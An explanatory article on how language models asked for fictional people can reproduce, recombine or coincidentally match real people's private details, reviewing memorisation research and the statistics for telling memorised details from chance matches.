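# When Requests for Fictional Examples Surface Real People's Private Details

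## What does a language model do when asked to invent a person?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from training data, a huge body of text that developers collect largely from the web, and much of that text is about real people. Users often ask a model to invent a person, such as a patient for a teaching case, a character in a thriller, or a row of dummy customers for testing a website. The answer can contain a real person's name, phone number or life history.

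An early example comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model generated a news story about a real murder. The story named a culprit, gave an age, and described an indictment and an arrest. The named person was real, but was the victim of an unrelated murder.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) first described the case. The researchers gave GPT-2 either no prompt or a few words of web text and let it generate more. They didn't ask for a story, so the case doesn't show how often requests for fiction reveal real people's private details. But a language model uses the same process to generate text when asked for fiction.

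### One procedure for inventing and recalling

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of such predictions:

Pr(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This step is called sampling, and it is why the same request can produce a different name each time. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) gives a simple example of how training data affects the probabilities. After "Mary had a little", a model will give "lamb" a high probability. If one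 training document had repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times, the model might produce "wombat" instead.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives each token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/t), where t is the temperature. If three candidate surnames have scores of 3, 2 and 0, then at t = 1 the highest-scoring name has a 71 per cent chance of being chosen and the lowest about 4 per cent. At t = 2, their chances are 55 and 12 per cent. A high temperature makes it harder for a model to stay on a long memorised passage, because the software eventually picks a different word. Carlini and colleagues therefore started some of their samples at a high temperature and lowered it over the first 20 tokens. But temperature applies to all tokens in the same way, so it does not separate names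 that belong to real people from names that don't.

A request for a fictional person adds text to the context, which is everything the model can read when it computes the next token. The added text changes the probabilities, often a great deal, but the model still generates each token by the same process. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of an ordinary-looking San Francisco street address, it supplied a correct zip code for the city. A user who wanted an imaginary address would have got one with a real zip code.

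Models also invent details when asked for real ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They explain that pretraining fits a probability distribution to text, and a birthday follows no pattern from which a model could work it out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The same sampling process produces both invented and recalled dates, so a request for a fictional character can fail in the opposite way, by returning a real person's birthday.

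Fictional framing also does not change what the model has learned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether the model internally represented statements as true or false. Instructions to play the part changed the answers but had little effect on the probe readings. Playing Darwin differs somewhat from inventing a landlord, but neither prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

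### No step checks whether the name is taken

Sampling includes no step that checks whether a name belongs to a real person. A model that writes token by token can still prepare words in advance. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku had a rhyme word internally active before it began the line that would end in it. A model might have a character's name ready in the same way, but that would not mean it had checked whether the name belongs to anyone.

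Language models can distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals inside Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether the model can recall facts about a name. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the smaller model, it declined almost every question about unfamiliar entities. When they strengthened the "known" signal, it made up facts about a nonexistent player. Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Haiku, which declines factual questions by default unless a familiar name switches that default off.

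That falls short of a privacy check, because a private person who appears on two web pages may well register as unknown, and so may a name that nobody has. Both experiments also involved factual questions, which the model can decline to answer, whereas a user who wants a character hasn't asked a question about anyone.

Models can tell fairly well whether an entity is real when asked directly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asked models whether a given entity was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words. For real entities, the models put about 95 per cent on "real". But someone has to ask, and private individuals are much harder to classify than well-known entities. For *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), researchers needed made-up names that were unheard of, so they wrote the names and then searched the web for each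 one.

### What pretraining and chat training contribute

Pretraining, the first of two stages in building a chat model, produces a base model, which only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who can simulate a vast range of characters, modelled on both the real and the fictional people in the training data. The training objective is the same for both. It rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that came next, whether the text is a novel or a staff directory.

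A language model invents people using what it learned in pretraining, which includes text about real people. OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* says that the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens and that some of the data may include personal information. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* adds that ChatGPT does not "copy and paste" from its training data. This is fair as a description of storage, since the weights do not hold web pages as files, but too strong as a description of what language models can output. Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages from GPT-2 that matched its training text exactly. If training has made each successive token of a passage very likely, which repetition in the data can cause, sampling will reproduce the passage even though the model has no stored copy.

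Chat training, the second stage, uses dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforces the answers that developers prefer. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. It also teaches the model to refuse some of them. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to avoid answering requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, but a request for an imaginary dentist does not look like a request of that kind.

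Chat models still contain most of the text they memorised, though they seldom emit training data under standard tests. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how further training made ChatGPT reproduce pieces of newspaper articles.

Chat training strongly affects which names a model chooses. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Elias" was in 26.5 per cent, "Mara" in 16.7 and "Elara" in 13.1. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in published novels, and pretraining text could not explain its frequency either. The names were more common in the stories used for chat training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any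 of the 11 words. Something in chat training evidently amplifies a small set of examples, though Hamilton and Mimno leave open what it is.

Reusing a few first names is mildly good for privacy, since "Elias" on its own identifies nobody. But this habit is not a safeguard, and it reveals little about how models handle requests that need a surname, an employer and a phone number. Efforts to make names more varied don't add a check for whether the invented details belong to a real person. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared ways of getting more varied names across 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning the most common names mostly shifted the clustering to other names. Their own method worked far better, but its "verify" step tests only whether a first name has come up too often. They count it in a method's favour when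 the names it picks appear in civil registries.

### Four routes into invented text

A real person can enter an invented answer in four ways, and they differ in where the detail comes from.

In verbatim reproduction, the output exactly matches a stretch of training text. For example, a user might ask for a dummy supplier record and receive a working surveyor's name, office address and fax number, in the same order as on the surveyor's web page. GPT-2 similarly reproduced one man's contact details, which Wallace and colleagues could find on only six web pages. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated verbatim reproduction as a privacy threat, because exact extraction typically needs text that occurs repeatedly in the training data. That may be right for most text, but the argument does not apply to the other three routes.

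Recombination joins true details of one or more real people to each other or to invented ones. A user might ask for a case study on burnout and get one about a real teacher, set at the school where that teacher works, describing a breakdown that never happened. The GPT-2 murder story is an example, as is another sample from Carlini and colleagues, which opened with the memorised biography of a pornography producer and then wrongly described a fashion model as a pornographic actress. No training document contained either combination, so a search for long copied passages would find the true fragments but miss the false claims. Recombination is arguably the worst of the four for the person concerned, because the accurate details make the false ones believable.

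An invented name can match a real person by chance, even if no training document mentions that person. For example, a novelist might ask for a corrupt notary in a real market town. The model combines a common first name with a common surname, and the town happens to have a notary with that name. Such matches are more likely when the name sounds natural, which is generally what users want. Invented phone numbers can also belong to real subscribers, and the odds depend on how densely a country has filled its number ranges.

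The last route is copying from the context, which would still happen if a developer removed every personal detail from the training data. The context includes the prompt, the earlier conversation and any page the system has retrieved, and models are good at repeating what it contains. Suppose a shop manager pastes in a customer's email about a broken dishwasher, gets help with the reply, and then asks for a sample complaint for staff training. The sample comes back with the customer's surname and the same broken dishwasher.

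### Why the user is unlikely to notice

The four routes produce text that looks alike. A surveyor copied from a website and an invented one both appear as a plausible name and address. To identify memorised text, Carlini and colleagues had to search the web by hand for each of 1,800 samples, then ask OpenAI to compare the likely matches with GPT-2's training data. They also found that GPT-2 could reproduce material that had since disappeared from the web and that a search would no longer find.

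Someone who asked for fiction has no reason to search for a real person who matches the character. A reader of a factual answer may notice a wrong date or a misspelt name and look it up, but no detail of a made-up character can be wrong, and a specific, convincing one looks like good work. Only the person the details describe would recognise the mistake, and that person is not in the conversation.

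People then put the generated case study in a course pack, post the short story online, or load the dummy customer into a test database that may send real messages to the address it holds. Even publishers with good reason to be careful can miss memorised text. When OpenAI released 1,000 samples from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorised training example among them.

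## Which personal details do models memorise?

A model can repeat or recombine a real person's details only if it retained them in training, and it retains some much better than others. An email address that appears on thousands of web pages is more likely to be memorised than a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. Most details about private people appear rarely, so general memorisation figures can overstate the risk to them.

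### Size, repetition and matching text

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models given the opening of a passage from their training data would continue it exactly. Memorisation rose with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the opening.

All three relations were roughly log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. For copies, the relation has this form:

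share reproduced (%) = a + b × log₁₀(number of copies)

If, for illustration, a model reproduces 2 per cent of passages that occur once, and the share rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in copies, it reproduces 12 per cent of passages that occur 10 times, 22 per cent at 100 copies and 32 per cent at 1,000. The first nine extra copies therefore add as much as the last 900. Wallace and colleagues found six web pages containing the contact details that GPT-2 reproduced, and at six copies the share in this example is already close to 10 per cent. A real curve must flatten at some point because the share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

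The finding about length applies to text that matches the training data. A request for an invented patient seldom starts with the words that came before a real patient's details on a web page, yet most measurements of memorisation use such words as prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) therefore separates what a model can reproduce when given matching text from what it tends to reproduce without it.

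### Email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested whether models can reproduce people's contact details. They used Pythia, a family of open base models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They searched the Pile for email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network), checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine ones. For each, they gave the model up to 80 tokens that came just before it in the original document. The model continued by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one answer.

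Pythia-6.9b, which has 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the 483 email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers exactly. Pythia-160m, less than a fortieth of the size, reproduced 2.7 per cent. The published percentages work out at 42 of 214 email addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 phone numbers for the larger model, and 5, 6 and 2 for the smaller. Six phone numbers are too few to show much about the effect of size. On email and IP addresses, Pythia-2.8b did exactly as well as Pythia-6.9b.

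The models may have retained so few phone numbers partly because the Pile contains far fewer of them, an estimated 300,000 against 12.6 million email addresses. Email addresses may also be easier to guess, because they often contain the owner's name and employer, which the preceding text may have just given. The last digits of a phone number can't be inferred in this way. Some of the 42 email addresses could therefore be correct guesses rather than memorised text, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that cues in prompts inflate estimates of memorisation more generally.

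The evidence that longer training increases memorisation is mixed. Subramani and colleagues report in their abstract that memorisation rises with the amount of pretraining, but in their experiment the average score of Pythia-6.9b stayed about level over the second half of training, from 70,000 steps to the full 143,000.

That score measures similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the model's output into the true detail, dividing by the length of the true detail, and subtracting the result from 1. Shorter prompts lowered the score, but Pythia-6.9b still averaged 0.34 with only 10 tokens of original text. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than it may seem, because two unrelated 20-character email addresses score at least 0.5 if they share a ten-character ending, as addresses at the same mail provider can.

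The exact matches are more convincing, but the overall rate does not show how many copies of an address there were, which matters most for a private person. A helpdesk address on thousands of pages and a private address on one page count equally towards that rate.

### Details that appear only a few times

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses a definition of memorisation that accounts for rarity. A string is "k-eidetic memorised" if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. Memorising a common word, which has a high k, exposes nobody, so the worrying cases are strings with a low k, such as a name and phone number from one or two documents.

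*Position* argues that exact reproduction of text seen fewer than four times in pretraining poses no significant privacy risk. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this claim because the researchers controlled the number of copies. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on web text, to which they had added biographies of nonexistent people and the openings of real court records. Each biography gave a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and ID string. The researchers assigned these texts at random to be absent or to appear up to 256 times, so they could separate the effect of repetition from any differences in how easy the texts were to learn.

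When the training data contained 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the larger model was close to 100 per cent accurate at identifying a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only the name. A request for a fictional character usually includes neither a real person's name nor their biography.

Seeing four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the 8-billion-weight model assign it a measurably higher probability, although exact reproduction only started to show at 16 copies. On some sets of test questions, accuracy rose after the model had seen the question and answer once. The argument in *Position* therefore holds up reasonably well for exact copying in this experiment, but a model can learn something from a text after seeing far fewer copies than it needs to recite it. That might be enough for it to put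 a real person's name next to the right town in an invented biography.

Sixteen copies is not a general threshold for memorisation. The same number had less effect when Wei and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of training data, because the added text made up a smaller share of the whole. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens are proportionally the same as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, the amount they give for Llama 3, and few private people's phone numbers appear 2,400 times. But the 8-billion-weight model memorised more than the smaller one at every level of repetition, and leading models are now far stronger than either. These opposing effects of data size and model size don't establish a number of web pages below which a person is safe.

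The finished model had not memorised texts that the researchers added only during the first quarter of training. Texts added only in the last quarter were memorised better than texts spread throughout. Whether a model retains someone's old forum post may therefore depend partly on when the post appeared in training.

In another run, the researchers replaced repeated biographies with reworded versions, and the models could still supply the details. At high levels of repetition, the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded versions was better at supplying details from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. Private people appear on the web in much the same way, since an employer, a local paper and a running club may each describe the same person in different words. Removing repeated text would leave many of these descriptions in place.

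Models also retained some kinds of detail from a biography better than others. They could reconstruct email addresses from every type of prompt. They could complete ID strings when given the full biography but not the name alone, and they did poorly on occupations when given little more than a name. This unevenness lends itself to recombination, because a model that has retained a person's email address but not their occupation can fill the gap with something plausible.

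*TRAP* (2026) suggests why arbitrary details are harder to retain. In its experiments with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), models first learned what the examples had in common, then what was specific to each if training continued. Memorisation kept rising until models had made roughly ten times as many passes over the data as was best for handling new examples. A birth date or phone number is almost entirely specific to its example, so a model would tend to learn it late. Pretraining usually makes few passes over the data, so a model is unlikely to memorise a detail that appears on one page, but this protection is lost when a company repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its customer emails.

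### Facts that a model links to a name

A model can associate a fact with a person without being able to recite any passage about them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a dataset called WikiMem to test for such associations. It tests 15 models on 200 people from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half of these people have a large web presence and half a small one. The five facts tested for each person are occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship.

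The difficulty is that names carry information. A model that has no data on a particular person can still assign "Portuguese" a high probability after a Portuguese surname. Staufer therefore compared the real name with altered spellings, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The measure uses the negative logarithm of a value's probability, which is larger the less the model expects the value. The full formula also contains a generic subject, "This person", but at the setting Staufer used those terms cancel and the score becomes:

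score(v) = average of −log P(v | altered name) − [−log P(v | real name)]

Suppose "nurse" has a value of 5 after the real name and 6 after the altered names, while "biologist" has 9 and 12. "Nurse" is the more probable answer because its value is lower, but "biologist" gets the higher score (12 − 9 = 3, against 6 − 5 = 1) because the real name raises its probability more. Staufer ranked the true value against 100 false ones by this score and counted a fact as memorised only if the true value came first in all 11 phrasings of the sentence.

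By that strict standard, Llama 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 per cent of those about lesser-known people. For Pythia-6.9b, the figures were 26.3 and 11.7 per cent. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the rate for someone who appears only on a school website is probably lower still. Larger models did not reliably memorise more. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised 18.7 per cent of the facts about lesser-known people, less than the 8-billion-weight version.

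Training models to follow instructions did not remove these links. The instruction-trained versions scored higher than their base models on everything except gender. Wording also had a large effect. If one successful phrasing is enough to count, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1-8B rises from 38.8 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

The rates fell when Staufer placed other true facts about the person before the sentence. Wei and colleagues found the opposite, but their extra facts came in the same words and order as in the training data. Matching the training text seems to have helped the models more than the additional information did.

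### What a name gives away

Most people have no Wikidata entry. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 residents of the European Union entered their own names into a tool that queried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each chose three of 50 features, provided the true answers, and then judged the model's output. They rated 45 per cent of its top answers as correct.

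The rate varied greatly between features. The last column gives the share of participants who said they had seen the information online or put it there.

| Feature | Top answer correct | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Place of residence | 29% | 58% |
| Academic degree | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |

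None of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions was right. The samples are small, but an earlier survey by the same researchers found that these were the details people most feared a model would produce.

Much of this pattern looks like guessing from names. Accuracy was 50 per cent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28 per cent among those who didn't. Accuracy was no higher for rare names than for common ones, although a model that had memorised details about these people should do better on rare names, which fewer people share.

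The model correctly identified 61 per cent of the features that participants had seen or put online and 32 per cent of the others, which points towards memory. But guessing may explain some of this difference, because gender and native language are often online and also easy to guess. The model got most occupations and degrees wrong, although they were online about as often.

The prompts also gave away some of the answers. The tool sent GPT-4o the first two letters of the participant's true answer, along with 20 random two-letter fragments, and asked it to complete the word. The letters "fe" or "ma" are almost enough to determine a participant's gender. Staufer and Morehouse point out that the model was often right about blue eyes as well as brown, which always guessing the most common colour could not explain. But the hint might explain it, because every random fragment contained a vowel,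 so "bl" could only have come from a participant's own answer.

The audit also tested 100 famous people for comparison. GPT-4o gave their dates of birth with a precision of at least 83 per cent. The odds of guessing a full date are worse than one in 35,000, so the model had clearly memorised these dates. For ordinary participants, it gave the correct birth date in only 4 per cent of cases, even with two characters supplied. Gender, unlike a birth date, can often be guessed from a name. Once Staufer had corrected for names in the WikiMem study, the memorisation rate for gender was low, and it fell almost to zero in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1-8B.

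If a model invents a character with a Polish surname who grew up in Kraków and speaks Polish, that is therefore no sign that it has memorised anyone. But its guesses about hometown and language will be true of many real people with that surname, so a chance match can look much like a leak.

### Details that are almost right

Tests for exact reproduction can miss a detail that a model has nearly memorised. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) measures near-memorisation by counting how many of the last n tokens of a training passage the model fails to rank first, given the true text before each one. If this count, k, is 0, greedy decoding reproduces the ending exactly.

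Suppose a training document contains the staff number 41 07 93, and the model treats each pair of digits as a token. The model ranks 41 first, but then ranks 00 slightly above 07. Greedy decoding picks 00 and might produce 41 00 00, which looks like a placeholder. If someone supplies the 07, the model completes the number with 93. The model failed to rank only one of the three correct tokens first, although the output suggests that it had memorised almost nothing.

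Chen and Shokri applied the measure to the final ten tokens of 7,000 passages from the Pile. Pythia-6.9b got all ten right in 10.5 per cent of passages and missed one or two in another 18.7 per cent. It did best on computer code, where it got all ten right in more than 40 per cent of passages. When the correct token was not the model's top prediction, it was still among the 20 most probable about 80 per cent of the time.

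They describe all the passages with at least one miss, 89.5 per cent of the total, as partially memorised. That is too broad, because a model can predict many tokens in text it has never seen, such as "of" in "the United States of America", and the count does not separate those from tokens it could only have memorised. The test passages contained no sensitive details, so 18.7 per cent is not a rate for phone numbers or addresses. A near miss in a string of random digits would be much better evidence of memorisation than one in ordinary prose.

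Chat models normally use sampling, so they can produce memorised details that greedy decoding narrowly misses. For example, suppose nine of the true tokens in a ten-token detail each have a probability of 90 per cent, and the other has 30 per cent while a wrong token has 50 per cent. Greedy decoding will never produce the detail, but given the right preceding text, sampling will produce it with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.3, or about one time in nine. One answer that omits the detail is therefore weak evidence that the next will omit it too.

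An almost-correct detail can also do harm. A phone number with one wrong digit may belong to someone else, who never appeared in the training data and now gets the calls. Parts of a number can be informative too. Subramani and colleagues found that models reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers, though a model might be able to guess an area code from a city named in the preceding text.

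If a model reproduces a case history with one wrong token, such as the patient's age, a search for exact matches would miss the passage, but the patient's colleagues could still recognise them from the name, employer and illness.

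## How can a memorised person be told from a chance match?

When an invented character shares a name with a real person, the model may have memorised that person, or it may have combined two common names and matched someone by chance. The text looks the same either way. To judge which is more likely, one has to estimate how probable the match would have been if the person had not appeared in the training data. For names and phone numbers, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

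### How many people share an invented name

Take a country of 340 million people, roughly the size of the United States, and a character whose first name and surname each belong to 0.1 per cent of the population. Those shares are assumptions, chosen to keep the numbers round. For scale, the Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* lists 2,442,977 people called Smith, about 0.8 per cent of the population, so the surname in this example is about an eighth as common as Smith. If first names are independent of surnames, the expected number of people with both is:

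340,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 340

Suppose the story is set in a city of 340,000 people, 0.1 per cent of the population. The expected number falls to 0.34. The Poisson formula, which works well for counts of rare, independent events, gives the chance that at least one such person lives there as 1 − e^(−0.34), or about 29 per cent. If the character also has an occupation that 0.1 per cent of people share, the expected number drops to about 0.0003.

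| What has to match | Expected number of people | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| First name and surname | 340 | almost 100% |
| The same, in the city | 0.34 | 29% |
| The same, in the city and the occupation | 0.00034 | 0.034% |

A nationwide search for the character's name would therefore find somebody whether or not the model had memorised anyone, so a match on name alone is very weak evidence of memorisation. A match on name, city and occupation is stronger evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that one invented character in 1,000 comes from memory, and that these characters always match a real person on all three details. A batch of 10,000 characters would then contain ten memorised people and three or four coincidental matches on all three details, so about 75 per cent of the full matches would be memorised people. If only the name and city had to match, there would be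 nearly 2,900 coincidental matches alongside the ten memorised people.

This calculation assumes that the details are independent, and often they aren't. The Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) notes that surnames cluster by racial and Hispanic origin group, and that 91 per cent of people called Garcia identified as Hispanic in 2020. First names popular in the same group will occur with those surnames more often than simple multiplication implies. If both names in the example occurred only within one group making up a fifth of the population, each would belong to 0.5 per cent of that group, and the expected number of people with both would be 68,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 1,700, five times as many as before. If the group is concentrated in the city where the story takes place, the local figure rises further.

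First names also vary with age. The Census Bureau found little overlap between the most popular names for babies born in 2020 and those in the whole population. Occupations vary with age and sex too. The estimate of 340 holders can also be too high, since a name that combines a first name from one community with a surname from another will have fewer. The published census tables don't show how many people have a particular full name, because they count first names and surnames separately.

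Language models tend to produce details that go together, such as a name that suits a nurse's city and age, which makes chance matches with real people more common. A match is the strongest evidence of memorisation when the details do not predict one another, as with a surname, a house number and a birth date.

### Phone numbers that ring

A working phone number is weaker evidence of memorisation than a matching name. If half the numbers in a range are in use, at least one of three random numbers from that range will be in use 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³).

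The official US share is somewhat higher. According to the FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), a report from the American telecommunications regulator, phone companies held 1,787 million numbers at the end of 2024 and had assigned 1,038 million of them, or 58.1 per cent, to users. (The report's highlights give 53.1 per cent, which does not agree with its tables.) At 58.1 per cent, three random numbers would include at least one subscriber's number 93 per cent of the time. The figure is 99 per cent in Washington, DC, where 77.4 per cent of numbers are in use, and 65 per cent in Alaska, where 29.3 per cent are.

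The FCC counts only numbers in blocks that phone companies hold, so ten random digits would match a subscriber's number less often than its figures suggest. But users usually want a number that looks real, and a model that has learned real area codes and prefixes will often generate one in those blocks.

Coincidence becomes a poor explanation when the number belongs to someone with the character's name. If 340 people share the name and each has one number, a random choice from the 1,787 million will reach one of them about once in five million tries. In that case, the number probably came from the training data or from something in the context.

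### Training models with and without the text

Even when the matching text is known to be in the training data, it may be unclear whether the model needed it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Those exact words may well occur in the training data, but "John Doe" is such a common placeholder that the model could have produced it anyway.

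The most direct test is to train some models with the text and others without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a training text x as:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that the model ranks as most likely, given the true text before each one. If models trained with a staff page get 80 per cent of its tokens right and models trained without it get 35 per cent, the page scores 0.45. A page filled in from a common template might score only 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, even though every model could reproduce most of it.

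Training involves so much randomness that comparing a single pair of models would not give a reliable answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of about 2 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300. In the news dataset, oddly formatted text, such as tables and passages in capitals, scored highest, followed by reports of specific events, which name many private people. Near-identical notices about stock options scored about 0.04.

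Among documents that had near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found the opposite for exact reproduction, which becomes more likely with more duplicates. The scores fall because they measure the effect of removing one copy, which changes little if the others stay in the data. A low score makes sense for a stock notice but can mislead when the concern is a person. Someone whose name and employer appear on 40 pages could score close to zero on every page, even though the model has memorised both facts. To test for memory of that person, researchers would have to remove all 40 pages.

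The same set of models can also trace the source of new text, such as an invented biography. Zhang and colleagues measure a training document's "counterfactual influence" by comparing how well models trained with and without it predict another text. If models that never saw a certain obituary were much worse at predicting a character's details, the obituary would be the likely source. When they tried the method on 24,576 generated news articles, they found few that depended strongly on one document, though their experiment covered only part of the data behind those articles. This would be the ideal test for a suspicious character, but it is impractical because it would require training hundreds of copies of a leading chat model.

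### Trying unrelated prompts

Tiwari and colleagues propose a cheaper test that needs only one model, which they call prior-aware memorisation. It asks whether the model is also likely to produce the same words after unrelated text. An ending s counts as memorised with its original opening p if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m  and  P(s | p) / P(s) > n

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues p with s. P(s) is the average probability of s after many random openings from the training data (5,000 in the large tests). The threshold m sets how easily the model must produce s, and n sets how closely s must be tied to p. The value of n was chosen for each model by measuring the ratio for phrases that are easy for language models to predict.

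Suppose a model gives a name a probability of 20 per cent after the opening of a local news story. If the name's average probability after unrelated openings is 5 per cent, the ratio is 4 and the name is probably a stock name for the model. If the average is 0.001 per cent, the ratio is 20,000 and the model has evidently learned a link between the name and that story.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the method against counterfactual memorisation on 50 names and other entities from Wikipedia text, and found a correlation of 0.71. When they applied it to two families of base models, Llama and OPT, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that counted as memorised under older tests failed the new one. About 40 per cent failed even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data, so a word-for-word match with a rare passage is not conclusive evidence of memorisation.

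A model may have learned about a person even if the name fails the test. One of the low-scoring examples was "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", a real lawyer from the Watergate investigation, whom the model can only have learned about from its training data. This is a serious weakness for fiction, because if a model had retained a private person's name so strongly that it used the name in story after story, P(s) would be high, the ratio would be low, and the test would class the name as merely common.

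Most users also can't run the test, because they don't know the original opening and can't see the model's probabilities. Tiwari and colleagues ran their large tests only on base models, because chat training changes what text the model is likely to produce and could bias the estimate of P(s).

False alarms are a wider problem in this research. The workshop paper *Are Samples Extracted From Large Language Models Memorized?* finds that stronger extraction methods often identify more memorised text but also tend to mislabel more text as memorised. At the same false-alarm rate, some methods that needed more computation extracted less than simple ones. A count of successful extractions therefore means little without an estimate of how many would have occurred without memorisation.

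### When the prompt gives the detail away

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how much apparent leakage comes from cues in the prompt, such as an owner's name that reappears in an email address. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, a public web dataset, and tested three models trained on it. In the main test, they gave each model the 100 tokens before a detail and took its most probable continuation.

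They measured the cue as the part of the detail that the prompt already contained:

c(s, p) = length of the longest unbroken string that s and p share ÷ length of s

Here s is the detail and p is the prompt, both in lower case and without spaces or punctuation. For email addresses, they scored the user name and the domain separately, left out endings such as ".com", and averaged the two scores, weighted by length. Suppose a prompt mentions Nora Quill, whose address has the user name "nora.quill" and the domain name "example". The prompt contains all nine letters of the user name in order, but its longest match with the seven-letter domain is one letter. The cue is then (9 × 1 + 7 × 1/7) / 16, or about 0.63. For phone numbers, they compared only the digits.

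The results for the largest model, mGPT3-13B, which has 13 billion weights, were:

| Detail | Reproduced exactly | Number of hits | Average cue, hits | Average cue, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.08% | 527 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone number | 0.23% | 118 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only email addresses with a cue below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the phone hits came from prompts that already contained most of the number, for instance in a fax number that differed by one or two digits. French accounted for 59 of the 118 phone hits, and the French data had many such near-duplicates. A handful of hits with little or no cue probably are memorised, including one Belarusian email address with a cue of zero and one English phone number with a cue of 0.20.

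The best evidence that the model was guessing comes from 16,826 further samples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same cue level, the model completed these addresses correctly about as often as the ones it had been trained on. If most of its correct answers had come from memory, it should have done clearly better on the addresses it had seen.

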